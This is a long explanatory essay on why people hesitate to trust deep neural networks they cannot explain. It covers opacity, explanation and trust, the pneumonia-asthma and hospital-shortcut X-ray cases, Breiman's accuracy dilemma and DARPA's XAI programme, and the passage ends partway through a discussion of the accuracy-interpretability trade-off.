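# The trust gap in deep learning: why people hesitate to trust models they cannot explain

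## What opacity, explanation and trust mean

A deep neural network is a computer model made of many layers of simple numerical operations. Its settings, called weights, come from training on data, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote. These networks read medical scans, screen loan applications, translate text and run chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers can inspect every number inside a network and still be unable to say why it refused one loan applicant and accepted another. A large literature links this to a lack of trust, arguing that people hesitate to depend on a system when nobody can explain its decisions to them. Whether they are right to hesitate, and whether explanations would help, depends a good deal on what we mean by opacity, explanation and trust.

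### How a network turns an input into an output

A toy network that scores loan applications has two inputs, income and debts, both in tens of thousands of dollars. Two hidden units, which are small intermediate calculations, sit between the inputs and the score. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative.

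- First unit = max(0, 2 × income − 1 × debts − 1)
- Second unit = max(0, −1 × income + 2 × debts − 2)
- Score = 1 × first unit − 2 × second unit − 1

The bank approves any application that scores above zero. For an applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 2, the first unit comes to 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. The second comes to −3 + 4 − 2 = −1, so it outputs zero. The score is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2, and the bank approves. If the same applicant had debts of 4, the first unit would come to 1 and the second to 3. The score would be 1 − 6 − 1 = −6, and the bank would refuse.

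The network has only nine numbers, so a patient reader can work out how it behaves. The second unit stays at zero until debts are large compared with income, and then it lowers the score. A small increase in debt lowers the approved applicant's score by one point per unit of debt, and the refused applicant's by five. The five is not one of the nine numbers, and no single weight gives the effect of debt for every applicant, because that effect depends on which units are active. The size of a weight can also mislead. Multiplying all three numbers in the first unit by ten and dividing that unit's weight in the score by ten leaves every applicant's score unchanged.

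Training sets the network's weights. It starts from random values, compares the network's outputs with known answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Nobody decided that income should count double in the first unit, so no designer can explain why it does.

Large language models have billions of weights, and the units in one layer feed the units in the next. Two hidden units can be on or off in four combinations, each with its own formula for the score. Three hundred units allow up to 2^300 combinations, more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, though real inputs would trigger only some of them. A printout of all the weights is a complete record of the calculation, but it doesn't give a reason for the result. A refused applicant wants a reason such as "your debts are too high for your income", which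 names something people recognise and tells the applicant what would have changed the outcome. A person can translate the toy network's calculation into a reason like that by hand, but nobody can do the same for a network with billions of weights just by reading them.

### Opacity and its neighbours

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons people call an algorithm opaque, using examples of systems that sort and rank people or their messages, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. A company or a state may keep the workings secret on purpose. The workings may be open to anyone who can read code, which most people cannot do. Or the opacity may come from the way machine learning itself works at the scale where it is useful. A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for a lack of technical skill, but neither helps much when a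 network's weights are already public and the people studying them are experts.

A system can be complex without being opaque. The software behind a national tax system may run to millions of lines, too many for one person to hold in mind. But somebody wrote each line for a purpose, and a team with enough time can trace a wrong tax bill back to the rule that caused it. A trained network has no such rules to trace. Each hidden unit does whatever lowered the error during training, which may not correspond to any concept people have a word for.

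The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the most cited definition of opacity in 2009. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge of it. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could never know all those elements, given the kind of being they are. Opacity is therefore relative to the person. The toy network is opaque to an applicant who has never seen it but transparent to the engineer who has worked through the sums.

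Whether a model is opaque to someone depends on which elements count as "relevant". For trust, the relevant elements are the reasons for an output, so a model is opaque to a person who cannot follow those reasons, even with full access to its weights. If the weights were the relevant elements, a network with billions of them would count as transparent to an engineer with the full printout, which seems wrong. Researchers still dispute whether today's networks are essentially opaque, or opaque only until somebody builds better tools for reading them.

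### Two ways of giving reasons

One response is to avoid opaque models and use interpretable ones, which are built so that a person can follow how they reach each output. Examples include a short list of rules or a small decision tree. The bank could replace its toy network with the rule "refuse if debts exceed income, otherwise approve". The loan officer could then read the exact procedure the computer follows.

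The other response keeps the opaque model and adds a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method after training to explain the output. A feature attribution is a post-hoc explanation that gives each part of the input a number for its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, one simple method multiplies each input by the rate at which the score changes with that input, which gives +12 for income and −20 for debts.

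Because the explanation is now separate from the model, it may not match what the model actually computes. Faithfulness is how closely the two match. "Each extra unit of debt lowers the score by one point" is faithful for the approved applicant but badly wrong for the refused one, although the same network scored both. Research on explaining model behaviour to people is called explainable AI, or XAI, which was also the name of a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency.

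### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Explainable AI often has trust as its stated aim. Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a system when they would lose something if it failed. Reliance is the observable act of following the system's output, whatever the person's attitude. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed research on how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers, and argued for distinguishing trust from reliance. They treat trust as an attitude that develops from beliefs about the machine and influences the intention to use it. That intention can lead to reliance, but other factors also affect whether it does. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to switch it on or because using it takes more effort than it saves, so a count of users is not a measure of trust.

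Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it relative to a "contract", a specific thing that people expect of the model, such as giving correct diagnoses or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. People may trust a model that is not trustworthy, or not trust one that is.

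Suppose a hospital buys a network that reads chest scans. It reads 95% of scans from the hospital's main machine correctly, but only 70% of scans from an older portable machine. A radiologist working alone reads 85% correctly from either machine. Given 100 scans from each, she gets 165 of the 200 right if she always follows the network and 170 if she always ignores it. If she follows it on the main machine's scans and relies on herself for the portable ones, she gets 180. She trusts the network too much in the first case and too little in the second, and raising or lowering her trust for all scans would not get her to 180. Her trust needs to match how trustworthy the network is on each kind of scan. That would bring her closer to appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

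Lee and See give real cases of both errors. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over even as it crashed the plane. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. Engineers call this kind of error misuse. They call the opposite error disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. The radiologist's case also shows why a single overall level of trust is a poor target. Her trust needs to be able to differ between a machine's functions or modes, which Lee and See call "functional specificity".

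People can also trust a model the right amount for the wrong reason. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the model's trustworthiness causes it. If a doctor trusts an accurate tool because its screens look polished, her trust is unwarranted, since it would survive a sharp drop in the tool's accuracy. They propose, roughly, measuring how much people trust a model, secretly making the model worse or better, and measuring again. The more trust rises or falls with the model's quality, the more of it was warranted. A good explanation of a bad model should therefore lower trust, and they count this among the proper goals of explainable AI.

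*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes two routes to warranted trust, intrinsic and extrinsic. Most of the disagreement over opaque models is about whether extrinsic trust is enough on its own. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing how the model reasons and finding that this matches one's own idea of sound reasoning, much as a patient might trust a doctor who cites respectable studies. A simple model does not guarantee it, because a layperson can follow every branch of a small decision tree without knowing whether those are the right branches for the disease in question. *Extrinsic* trust comes from behaviour, like trust in a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. For a model, the record may be test results, performance in actual use or an expert's verdict. Such trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it, since good results on one hospital's patients may not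 carry over to another's.

An explanation can help people decide when to trust a model, even if its overall record is poor. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model that is no more accurate than a coin toss. If an explanation reveals that the model does better for some groups of applicants than for others, a loan officer can anticipate its mistakes and tell when to rely on it, even though its accuracy has not changed.

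### How much people use AI, and how much they trust it

Many people use AI without thinking they can usually trust it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 US adults in March, found that 51% had used AI tools to research a topic, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 21% thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, while 76% answered "only some of the time" or "hardly ever". Since 51% and 76% add up to 127%, at least 27% of respondents must have used AI for research without thinking they could usually trust the information it produces.

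Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, reports more trust among AI users in a newer survey of nine countries, which he carried out with two colleagues for the Reuters Institute at Oxford. In the six countries with earlier data, 51% of respondents now use systems such as ChatGPT every week. Of the people who used AI to answer factual questions, 75% trusted the answers, and the share was about the same for advice and for news. These results differ from Quinnipiac's partly because Quinnipiac asked everybody about AI information in general, whereas the Oxford figures cover people who had chosen to use AI for a particular purpose. Those who distrust AI most often won't have used it. A person can also believe an AI's answer about train times and still think that AI in general is right only some of the time. When asked why they use AI, 64% of users cited faster and easier answers,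 and only 21% cited more reliable information than they get elsewhere.

People's doubts are more definite where mistakes are more serious. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Quinnipiac University Poll asked people to imagine an AI tool proven to read medical scans more accurately than a human. Even so, 81% wanted a human and the AI together, 14% a human alone and 3% the AI alone.

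The surveys establish that people have doubts about AI, but it would be a stretch to read them as a demand for explanations. A person who wants a second reader for a scan may be thinking of errors, or of having somebody to hold responsible. The 76% of Quinnipiac's respondents who said businesses are not transparent enough about their use of AI were complaining more about secrecy than about networks that experts cannot read. The claim that opacity causes or justifies the doubts needs separate arguments.

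### The arguments in dispute

Three arguments trace the lack of trust to deep networks and the state of research on them. The argument from interpretability is that people cannot rightly trust a system whose reasoning they cannot inspect, and nobody can adequately inspect a deep network's reasoning. The argument from accuracy is that the models that perform best are the hardest to explain, so anyone who insists on a good explanation must accept more errors. The argument from theory is that researchers have not agreed on what an explanation of a model is or how to tell a good one from a bad one, so existing explanations cannot yet justify trust.

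Two rival views reject the idea that people need explanations of opaque models before trusting them. One is that interpretable models can be about as accurate as deep networks on many of the decisions that matter most, so people need not depend on opaque models for those decisions. The other is that thorough testing of a system's behavior is enough to justify trusting it, even if no one can explain its outputs.

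## The argument that people cannot rightly trust what they cannot inspect

The argument from interpretability starts from the possibility that a model scores well on a test for reasons that have little to do with its task. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2018) imagines an image classifier trained on photographs in which the only orange objects are basketballs. It may learn to call anything orange a basketball. It would then do well on other photographs from the same collection but mislabel a pumpkin. Researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on something that happens to accompany the right answer in its data.

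1. A model can get good test results for the wrong reasons.
2. Wrong reasons stop working when conditions change.
3. Only by inspecting a model's reasoning can people find the wrong reasons before they do harm.
4. So people who trust a model without inspecting its reasoning are not justified in trusting it.

If nobody can adequately inspect a deep network, it follows that nobody is justified in trusting one. The argument depends most on its third step, that better tests could not reveal when a network relies on the wrong reasons. If they could, people could run those tests instead of inspecting the network.

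Camburu (2020) makes almost this argument in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, reasoning that people need explanations they can understand because networks exploit accidental correlations. Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) take a similar position in *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of the field. They hold that an explanation should be simple enough to understand and complete enough to let people anticipate what the system will do in many situations. These aims conflict in a large network, such as a popular image classifier that performs about ten billion operations on a single picture. Gilpin and colleagues consider it unethical to raise people's trust with a simplified description whose limits those people cannot understand.

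### Trust as more than reliance

Von Eschenbach (2021), in *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from the nature of trust, and his argument holds even if the model never makes a mistake. A customer can rely on a barista just because she makes good coffee. Trust requires more, because it leaves a person open to betrayal. By his definition, A trusts B to do something only if A has good reason to believe that B is competent to do it and would act on A's behalf.

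Von Eschenbach gives the example of a broker whose client cares strongly about climate change. The broker knows this but invests the client's money in coal plants and earns a good return. The client still has grounds to feel betrayed, because he cared how the broker made the money. To believe that somebody will act on your behalf, you need some idea of how and why they act, and an opaque network doesn't give you one. Von Eschenbach applies this to Deep Patient, a network that researchers built from the medical records of 700,000 people. It predicted diseases better than simpler algorithms, but the researchers could not tell how. He accepts that such a system may be more reliable than a doctor but denies that this is enough for trust.

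He thinks people need the reasons for the particular decision. He doesn't ask for a full account of how the model works, just as patients don't ask for a scan of their doctor's brain before agreeing to treatment.

"Acting on A's behalf" is hard to define for something without motives. *Trust in AI* (Shen, 2022) drops the condition for this reason and treats AI as a tool, for which only behaviour matters. A defender of von Eschenbach could reply that the condition requires a decision to rest on considerations the person would accept. A risk score that counts a defendant's race against him would fail that condition however accurate it was. That seems right, but people can also require that the model's behaviour not discriminate by race, and test for it.

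Von Eschenbach ends with a milder position than he started with, allowing that people can be justified in accepting the output of a network they cannot inspect. He finds current explanation methods too limited, and too technical for most people, to justify trust in the network itself. He therefore places the trust in what he calls the socio-technical system, which includes the people and institutions around the machine. The patient trusts the doctor, the doctor trusts a technician, and the technician presumably understands the explanations. But if the technician has only a table of test results, the doctor and the patient are relying on testing too, whether or not they know it.

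### The pneumonia model

The standard example of a dangerous wrong reason comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia. Treating the disease in hospital cost around twenty times as much as treating it at home, so researchers in Pittsburgh and elsewhere wanted a model that could identify the patients who would be safe at home.

The pneumonia researchers had two sets of patient records, which retellings tend to merge. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used the smaller set, which covered 2,287 patients treated in hospital or at home. The researchers trained eleven models on 1,601 of these patients and tested them on the other 686. Each model predicted which patients would have a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication or certain emergencies that required intensive care. The researchers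 scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The best neural network scored 0.863. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted factors, scored 0.774. The comparison is a little unfair to logistic regression, because it had scored 0.829 with half as much training data. The drop may have come from how the researchers chose its variables. A set of 35 if-then rules scored 0.851, which was not significantly worse than the network.

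The network also looked safe to use on paper. At one plausible setting, it would have sent home 394 of the 686 test patients, and five of those 394 had a dire outcome. Doctors had actually sent 280 home, and five of them also had a dire outcome. However, 132 of the network's 394 had been treated in hospital, and Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that they had to assume these patients would have done just as well at home.

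*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why this kind of assumption is dangerous. On one of the two data sets, a rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit, it would rate asthmatics as low risk and recommend sending them home, without the care that had kept them alive.

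The project rejected the neural network for use on patients and chose logistic regression instead. Nobody had seen the asthma rule inside the network, but the team inferred that it must have learned the pattern because the rule learner had. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. For example, pregnant women might also have received prompt care and so looked low-risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single negative weight that a person could see and change.

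Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues went back to the larger data set, which had 14,199 patients, with a kind of interpretable model called a GA2M. It adds up separate terms:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

Each term depends on one feature or a pair of features, so a person can view it as a graph or a heat map. This model had 56 terms, 46 for single features and 10 for pairs. The score is in log odds, so a baseline of about −2.2 means a 10% risk of death, and a term that adds one point from there raises the risk to about 23%.

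The graph for asthma showed that the model treated asthma as lowering the risk. A doctor could set that term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raised the risk, without changing the rest of the model. In the other graphs, Caruana and colleagues found two more suspicious patterns that researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients got earlier or more aggressive care. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) concluded that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a medical model before anyone uses it, however good its test results.

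The 1990s network's wide lead in accuracy over logistic regression comes from the smaller data set. On the larger one, where the 2015 model exposed the asthma pattern, the network had beaten logistic regression by only about 0.02. Retellings often suggest that a hidden flaw ruled out a vastly better network, which overstates its lead.

### The network that recognised the hospital

In the pneumonia project, nobody showed that the neural network itself relied on a wrong reason. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) came much closer to showing this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, with a network that looked for pneumonia in chest X-rays. This case is also from the past, though its networks were far larger than the earlier project's, with about seven million weights.

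A network was trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but 0.815 on images from a third source, in Indiana. The reason seems to be that 34% of the Mount Sinai images were positive for pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images. Using only the source of each image, and ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, gives an AUC of 0.861.

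Zech and colleagues trained another network solely to identify where an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two sources. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right, but most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This shows that the information was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test whether it did, the researchers built five training sets, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals.

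| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on images from familiar hospitals when the hospital more strongly predicted the diagnosis, but it did best on images from Indiana when the hospital did not predict the diagnosis at all. The Indiana figures are rough because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia, but the pattern is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a shortcut.

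The original score of 0.931 was misleading even without the Indiana results. It came from testing the network on combined data from two hospitals with very different rates of disease. When tested on each hospital separately, the same network scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. It performed about as well in Indiana as at the two hospitals that supplied its training data.

### Networks that may have no rules to find

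The argument so far depends on a network having reasons, good or bad, which a person could in principle find. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, doubts this. Traditional statistics predicts that a model with too many weights will memorise its training data and do badly on anything new. As networks grow, their error on new data starts to rise, but past a certain size it falls again, which researchers call double descent. Elton takes this as a sign that large networks interpolate, passing smoothly through the training examples and filling in the gaps, rather than extracting general rules.

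Suppose somebody trains a network on noisy points from the curve y = x², with x between −3 and 3. The network can give an answer close to 4 for an input of 2 because its training data includes nearby points. The data includes no points near 10 and, on Elton's account, the network has no squaring rule either, so there is no reason to expect it to give 100 for an input of 10.

If this is right, many explanations of networks are what Elton calls "just-so" stories. Somebody sees a highlighted patch over a cat's whiskers and concludes that the network recognises cats by their whiskers, when it is interpolating over a huge number of features. Elton's example comes from his work on finding the L1 vertebra in CT scans. A radiologist works down the spine to the last vertebra with ribs and picks the next one. Elton's networks were brittle, which made him suspect that they did something cruder, like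 picking the bright object just above the kidneys.

He doesn't think that Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models instead will work in general, least of all for images or language. His alternative is a network that gives an explanation with each decision, along with a confidence level for both. Somebody then has to check that the two are connected. Some networks for lung scans, for instance, output a cancer diagnosis and also a description of the nodule, such as how round it is, and their designers present the description as the explanation. Elton points out that the diagnosis may not depend on it at all. He suggests a score for each attribute A, summed over the units L in the last layer that the two outputs share:

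R(A) = Σ MI(L, diagnosis) × MI(L, A)

Mutual information (MI) measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The score is high when the same units carry information about both the diagnosis and the attribute. It is a useful check but not proof, since a unit can vary with a diagnosis without helping to produce it.

He also wants a "warning light" that comes on when an input lies outside the range of the training data. This would help with the curve but not with the pneumonia patients. The training data included many asthmatics, so the light would stay off even when the model recommended sending one home.

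Elton's general claim goes further than his evidence. The curve shows that a network can fit data without finding the rule behind it, but we would have to look inside other networks to know whether they do the same. His warning about tidy stories holds either way, because people who inspect an unfaithful explanation are not inspecting the model.

### Trust in what, and inspection of what?

Lipton objects that people who make this argument rarely define "trust" or "interpretability". If trust is just confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model can be trusted, and interpretability adds nothing. If trust is a feeling of ease, people may feel better about a model they understand even when the understanding serves no purpose. He also considers trust as willingness to hand over control, which depends on where the model makes mistakes. If it fails only where people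 also fail, they lose little by handing over control.

The argument makes most sense if trust means, as he also suggests, confidence that the model will do well at what people want when that differs from what they trained it to do. The pneumonia model was trained to predict which patients would die under the care they had received, but the hospital wanted to know who would be safe with less care.

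"Interpretability" is just as ambiguous. Lipton distinguishes three meanings: being able to work through the whole model in one's head, being able to understand each of its parts, and understanding how the training procedure behaves. A post-hoc explanation may provide none of these. A decision tree with thousands of branches can be harder to follow than a small neural network. In the pneumonia case, understanding the parts was enough, because people could see that the graph for asthma was dangerous without holding all 56 graphs in mind.

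Even a part of a model that looks clear can mislead. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age. A person who saw only a positive weight might conclude that vaccines cause flu.

### Would testing find the wrong reasons?

The first premise is well supported. Models do get good results for wrong reasons, although a few famous cases are not enough to establish how often. Whether a reason is wrong also depends on what the model is used for. For a hospital that wants to forecast deaths among its own inpatients, the asthma pattern is accurate and worth keeping.

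The second premise needs some revision, because a bad shortcut may keep working in one hospital after another. Zech and colleagues mention that X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the chest tube already inserted to treat it. A network that only detects tubes could score well in many hospitals, but it would miss emergency room patients who don't have a tube yet, and they need the diagnosis most.

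The third premise, that only inspection finds wrong reasons in time, is false as it stands, because tests can show that something is wrong without anyone reading the weights. Zech and colleagues found the hospital shortcut mainly by testing on images from elsewhere and by changing the training data. Similarly, *Evaluation of deep learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* (2021) reports that networks that did well on X-rays from familiar collections fell to as little as 48% accuracy on X-rays from other collections.

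But testing a model on a new population reveals only the shortcuts that fail there. If most hospitals rush asthmatics to intensive care, records from another hospital will also show that asthmatics tend to survive. The decisive test would be to send randomly chosen asthmatics home and see how many died, but no ethics board would allow it.

People could have caught the problem by asking where the data came from, without seeing inside the model. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, worked with the same 14,199 patients and pointed out that all of them had been in hospital. They warned that any model trained on these records assumes that patients at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. They didn't mention the asthma pattern, but their warning was reason enough not to send patients home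 on the model's advice without further checks.

Another option is to change the input and watch the output. The 1990s team could have switched "asthma" from no to yes in patients' records and checked whether the network's predicted risk went down, which would have tested their inference directly. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* (2024) describes a related method, in which researchers change which patients count as positive and which as healthy to find out whether a network is responding to COVID-19 or to pneumonia of any kind.

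Such tests help only if somebody thinks to run them. Trying 46 features one at a time is easy, but in a network the effect of one feature can depend on the others, as the effect of debt did in the toy loan network. There are 1,035 pairs of features and 15,180 groups of three, and an X-ray doesn't come with a list of features at all. Inspection has an advantage here because people can notice a pattern without suspecting it first, as Caruana and colleagues did when they saw the chest-pain pattern on the page. Shen believes that being able to run a model at will is enough for trust, but even he grants that interpretability can work with less data and helps when people cannot fully specify what they want from a model.

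Inspecting a model doesn't answer every question about it either. The 2015 model showed a jump in the risk of death at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues could see the jump but could not tell whether it came from doctors treating very old patients differently or from an error in the model.

Much depends on whether changing the input and watching the output counts as inspection. Gilpin and colleagues include such methods among explanations. If these methods count as inspection, the third premise becomes more plausible, but the claim that nobody can inspect deep networks is wrong, because people can do so at least in part. If inspection means following the network's internal reasoning, that claim is much stronger, but the X-ray case refutes the third premise. On either reading, the argument does not show that nobody can rightly trust a deep network. It does give good grounds for distrust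 when the only evidence is a high score on data like the training data, especially when using the model will change how people are treated.

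## The argument that accuracy comes at the cost of explanation

When the pneumonia researchers chose logistic regression over their neural network, they gave up some accuracy for a model they could understand. According to the argument from accuracy, this trade-off is to be expected, because the models that predict best are generally the hardest to explain.

### Breiman's dilemma

The classic statement of this view is older than today's deep networks. Leo Breiman, a statistician at Berkeley, had spent thirteen years as a consultant, predicting things like smog levels. In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), he complained that 98% of statisticians, by his estimate, began by assuming that some fairly simple formula had produced their data. He sided with the other 2%, who treated the process behind the data as unknown and judged a model by how well it predicted new cases.

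Breiman's main example was the decision tree, which sorts cases by asking yes-or-no questions. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability. He had once explained a large tree about delays in criminal trials to a roomful of Colorado judges, and afterward he heard one remark that he had always known a certain district was slow. But he gave trees only a B for prediction. A random forest predicts better. It builds 50 or 100 trees, each with some randomness in its construction, and combines their votes. Breiman gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, since nobody can follow a hundred trees at once.

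He compared single trees with forests on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. These are four of them:

| Data set | Number of inputs | Error, single tree | Error, forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 256 | 17.1% | 6.2% |
| Letters | 16 | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 25.3% | 24.2% |

Breiman concluded that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He called this the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. His conclusion is about all simple models, but the only ones in the table are single trees, and for diabetes the forest was hardly more accurate than the tree. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues in response that other interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones.

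Breiman thought people should get an accurate model first and then study it to understand their data. He tried this on the records of 155 hepatitis patients. Logistic regression wrongly predicted who would survive in 17.4% of cases, and a random forest in 12.3%. Judging by its weights, the logistic regression relied most on two of the 19 variables. But when Breiman ran it again with only those two, its error rose to 22.9%, which is worse than predicting that everybody survives (20.6%). He then shuffled the values of each variable in turn and measured how much the forest's error rose. It rose most for two other variables, and a forest that used either one alone had an error of only 14.3%.

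This is a good argument for accuracy, because a model that predicts badly can give a clear but mistaken picture of a disease. The shuffling is also a post-hoc explanation, so Breiman had already described the strategy that much of explainable AI later followed. But his own figures weaken the dilemma. When he gave logistic regression just one of the variables the forest had picked out, its error was 15.7%, or about five more mistakes in 155 patients than the full forest made.

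### DARPA's chart

Fifteen years later, DARPA put the same idea into a chart. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, presented the agency's planned research programme to possible applicants. His chart plots prediction accuracy against explainability, with deep learning at the accurate but unexplainable end, decision trees at the opposite end, and methods such as random forests in between.

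The chart's explainability axis is marked "notional", and neither axis has a scale. The chart is therefore a sketch of what the programme's planners believed about the methods of the day, not a plot of measurements. It also does not account for the task, although Breiman's results for digits and diabetes show how much the task matters.

DARPA also treated the trade-off as something research could change. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a progress update by Gunning (2017), includes a version of the chart with one curve for "Today" and another for "Tomorrow", and the programme aimed to move from the first to the second. Funding that work would have made little sense if nobody could improve explainability without losing accuracy.

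The programme began in May 2017 with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe three strategies. Some teams changed deep networks so that they learned features people could recognise, some tried to make interpretable models more capable, and others ran experiments on a finished opaque model to derive a simpler approximation. The stated goal was for users to "appropriately trust" these systems, so the plan was to have people do tasks with full, partial or no explanations and to measure their understanding, performance and trust. Gunning and Aha wrote that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, and again called their graph notional.

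The programme ended in 2021. In a retrospective that year, Gunning and three colleagues reported that explainability had sometimes improved performance, although they had initially assumed a tension between the two. They reasoned that training a system to give explanations provides extra feedback, which can help it learn the task better, though this may not be true in all cases. About 12,700 people took part in the teams' user studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, and explanations helped most when the AI was wrong. But explanations improved people's performance only on tasks that were hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. This preference is weak evidence of appropriate trust, since people can like explanations without getting better at spotting wrong answers.

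The idea behind the chart persisted despite these findings. The U.S. Department of Defense's *XAI* (2022), a short summary of the programme, still refers to a "performance-versus-explainability trade space". Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) include a similar chart in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of the field, though they note that simple models are competitive on simpler problems.

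### The cost of choosing an interpretable model

People use "the trade-off" for two different claims. One is that choosing an interpretable model means accepting lower accuracy. The other is that a simple explanation of a complex model cannot be fully faithful to it. Each claim needs its own argument, and either could matter even if the other did not.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put the claim about choosing a model into mathematical form. They don't try to define interpretability. They suppose only that somebody has sorted the available models into interpretable ones and the rest. Let M be the set of all the models under consideration, I the interpretable ones among them, and A(h) the share of new cases that a model h gets right. Then:

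max A(h) over all h in I ≤ max A(h) over all h in M

The inequality has to hold because every model in I is also in M. Dziugaite and colleagues write it with error rates, so their version compares two minima. The inequality is strict only if no interpretable model is as accurate as the best model in M. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) likewise says that the trade-off arises when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

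Suppose a bank knows only whether each applicant's income is high or low and whether their debts are high or low. The four groups are equally large, and they repay their loans at these rates:

| | Low debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 90% | 80% |
| Low income | 70% | 20% |

The best possible model refuses only people with both low income and high debts, and it is right 80% of the time. If the bank counts a model as interpretable only when it uses a single question, the best interpretable model approves everyone with a high income and refuses everyone else. It is right 70% of the time, so the bank loses ten percentage points of accuracy. But if the bank also allows rules with two questions, which are still easy to read, it can reach 80%, and no neural network could do better with the same information. The loss of accuracy therefore depends on both the problem and how strictly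 people define "interpretable".

The inequality compares a set of models with a larger set that contains it, so unlike DARPA's chart, it doesn't rank decision trees below neural networks. A tree that uses measurements chosen by a doctor may lie outside the set of networks it is compared with, and then it could be better or worse than those networks.

In practice, people pick the model that does best on a limited sample of data, which may not be the best model in the set. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore divide a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the set, and estimation error, which is the additional error from learning from a limited sample. Restricting the set can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error because a smaller set has fewer models that fit the sample by luck.

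Suppose the best model of all has an error of 10%, and the best interpretable one has an error of 13%:

| Training records | Models allowed | Approximation error | Estimation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | All | 10% | 8% | 18% |
| 500 | Interpretable only | 13% | 2% | 15% |
| 50,000 | All | 10% | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| 50,000 | Interpretable only | 13% | 0.2% | 13.2% |

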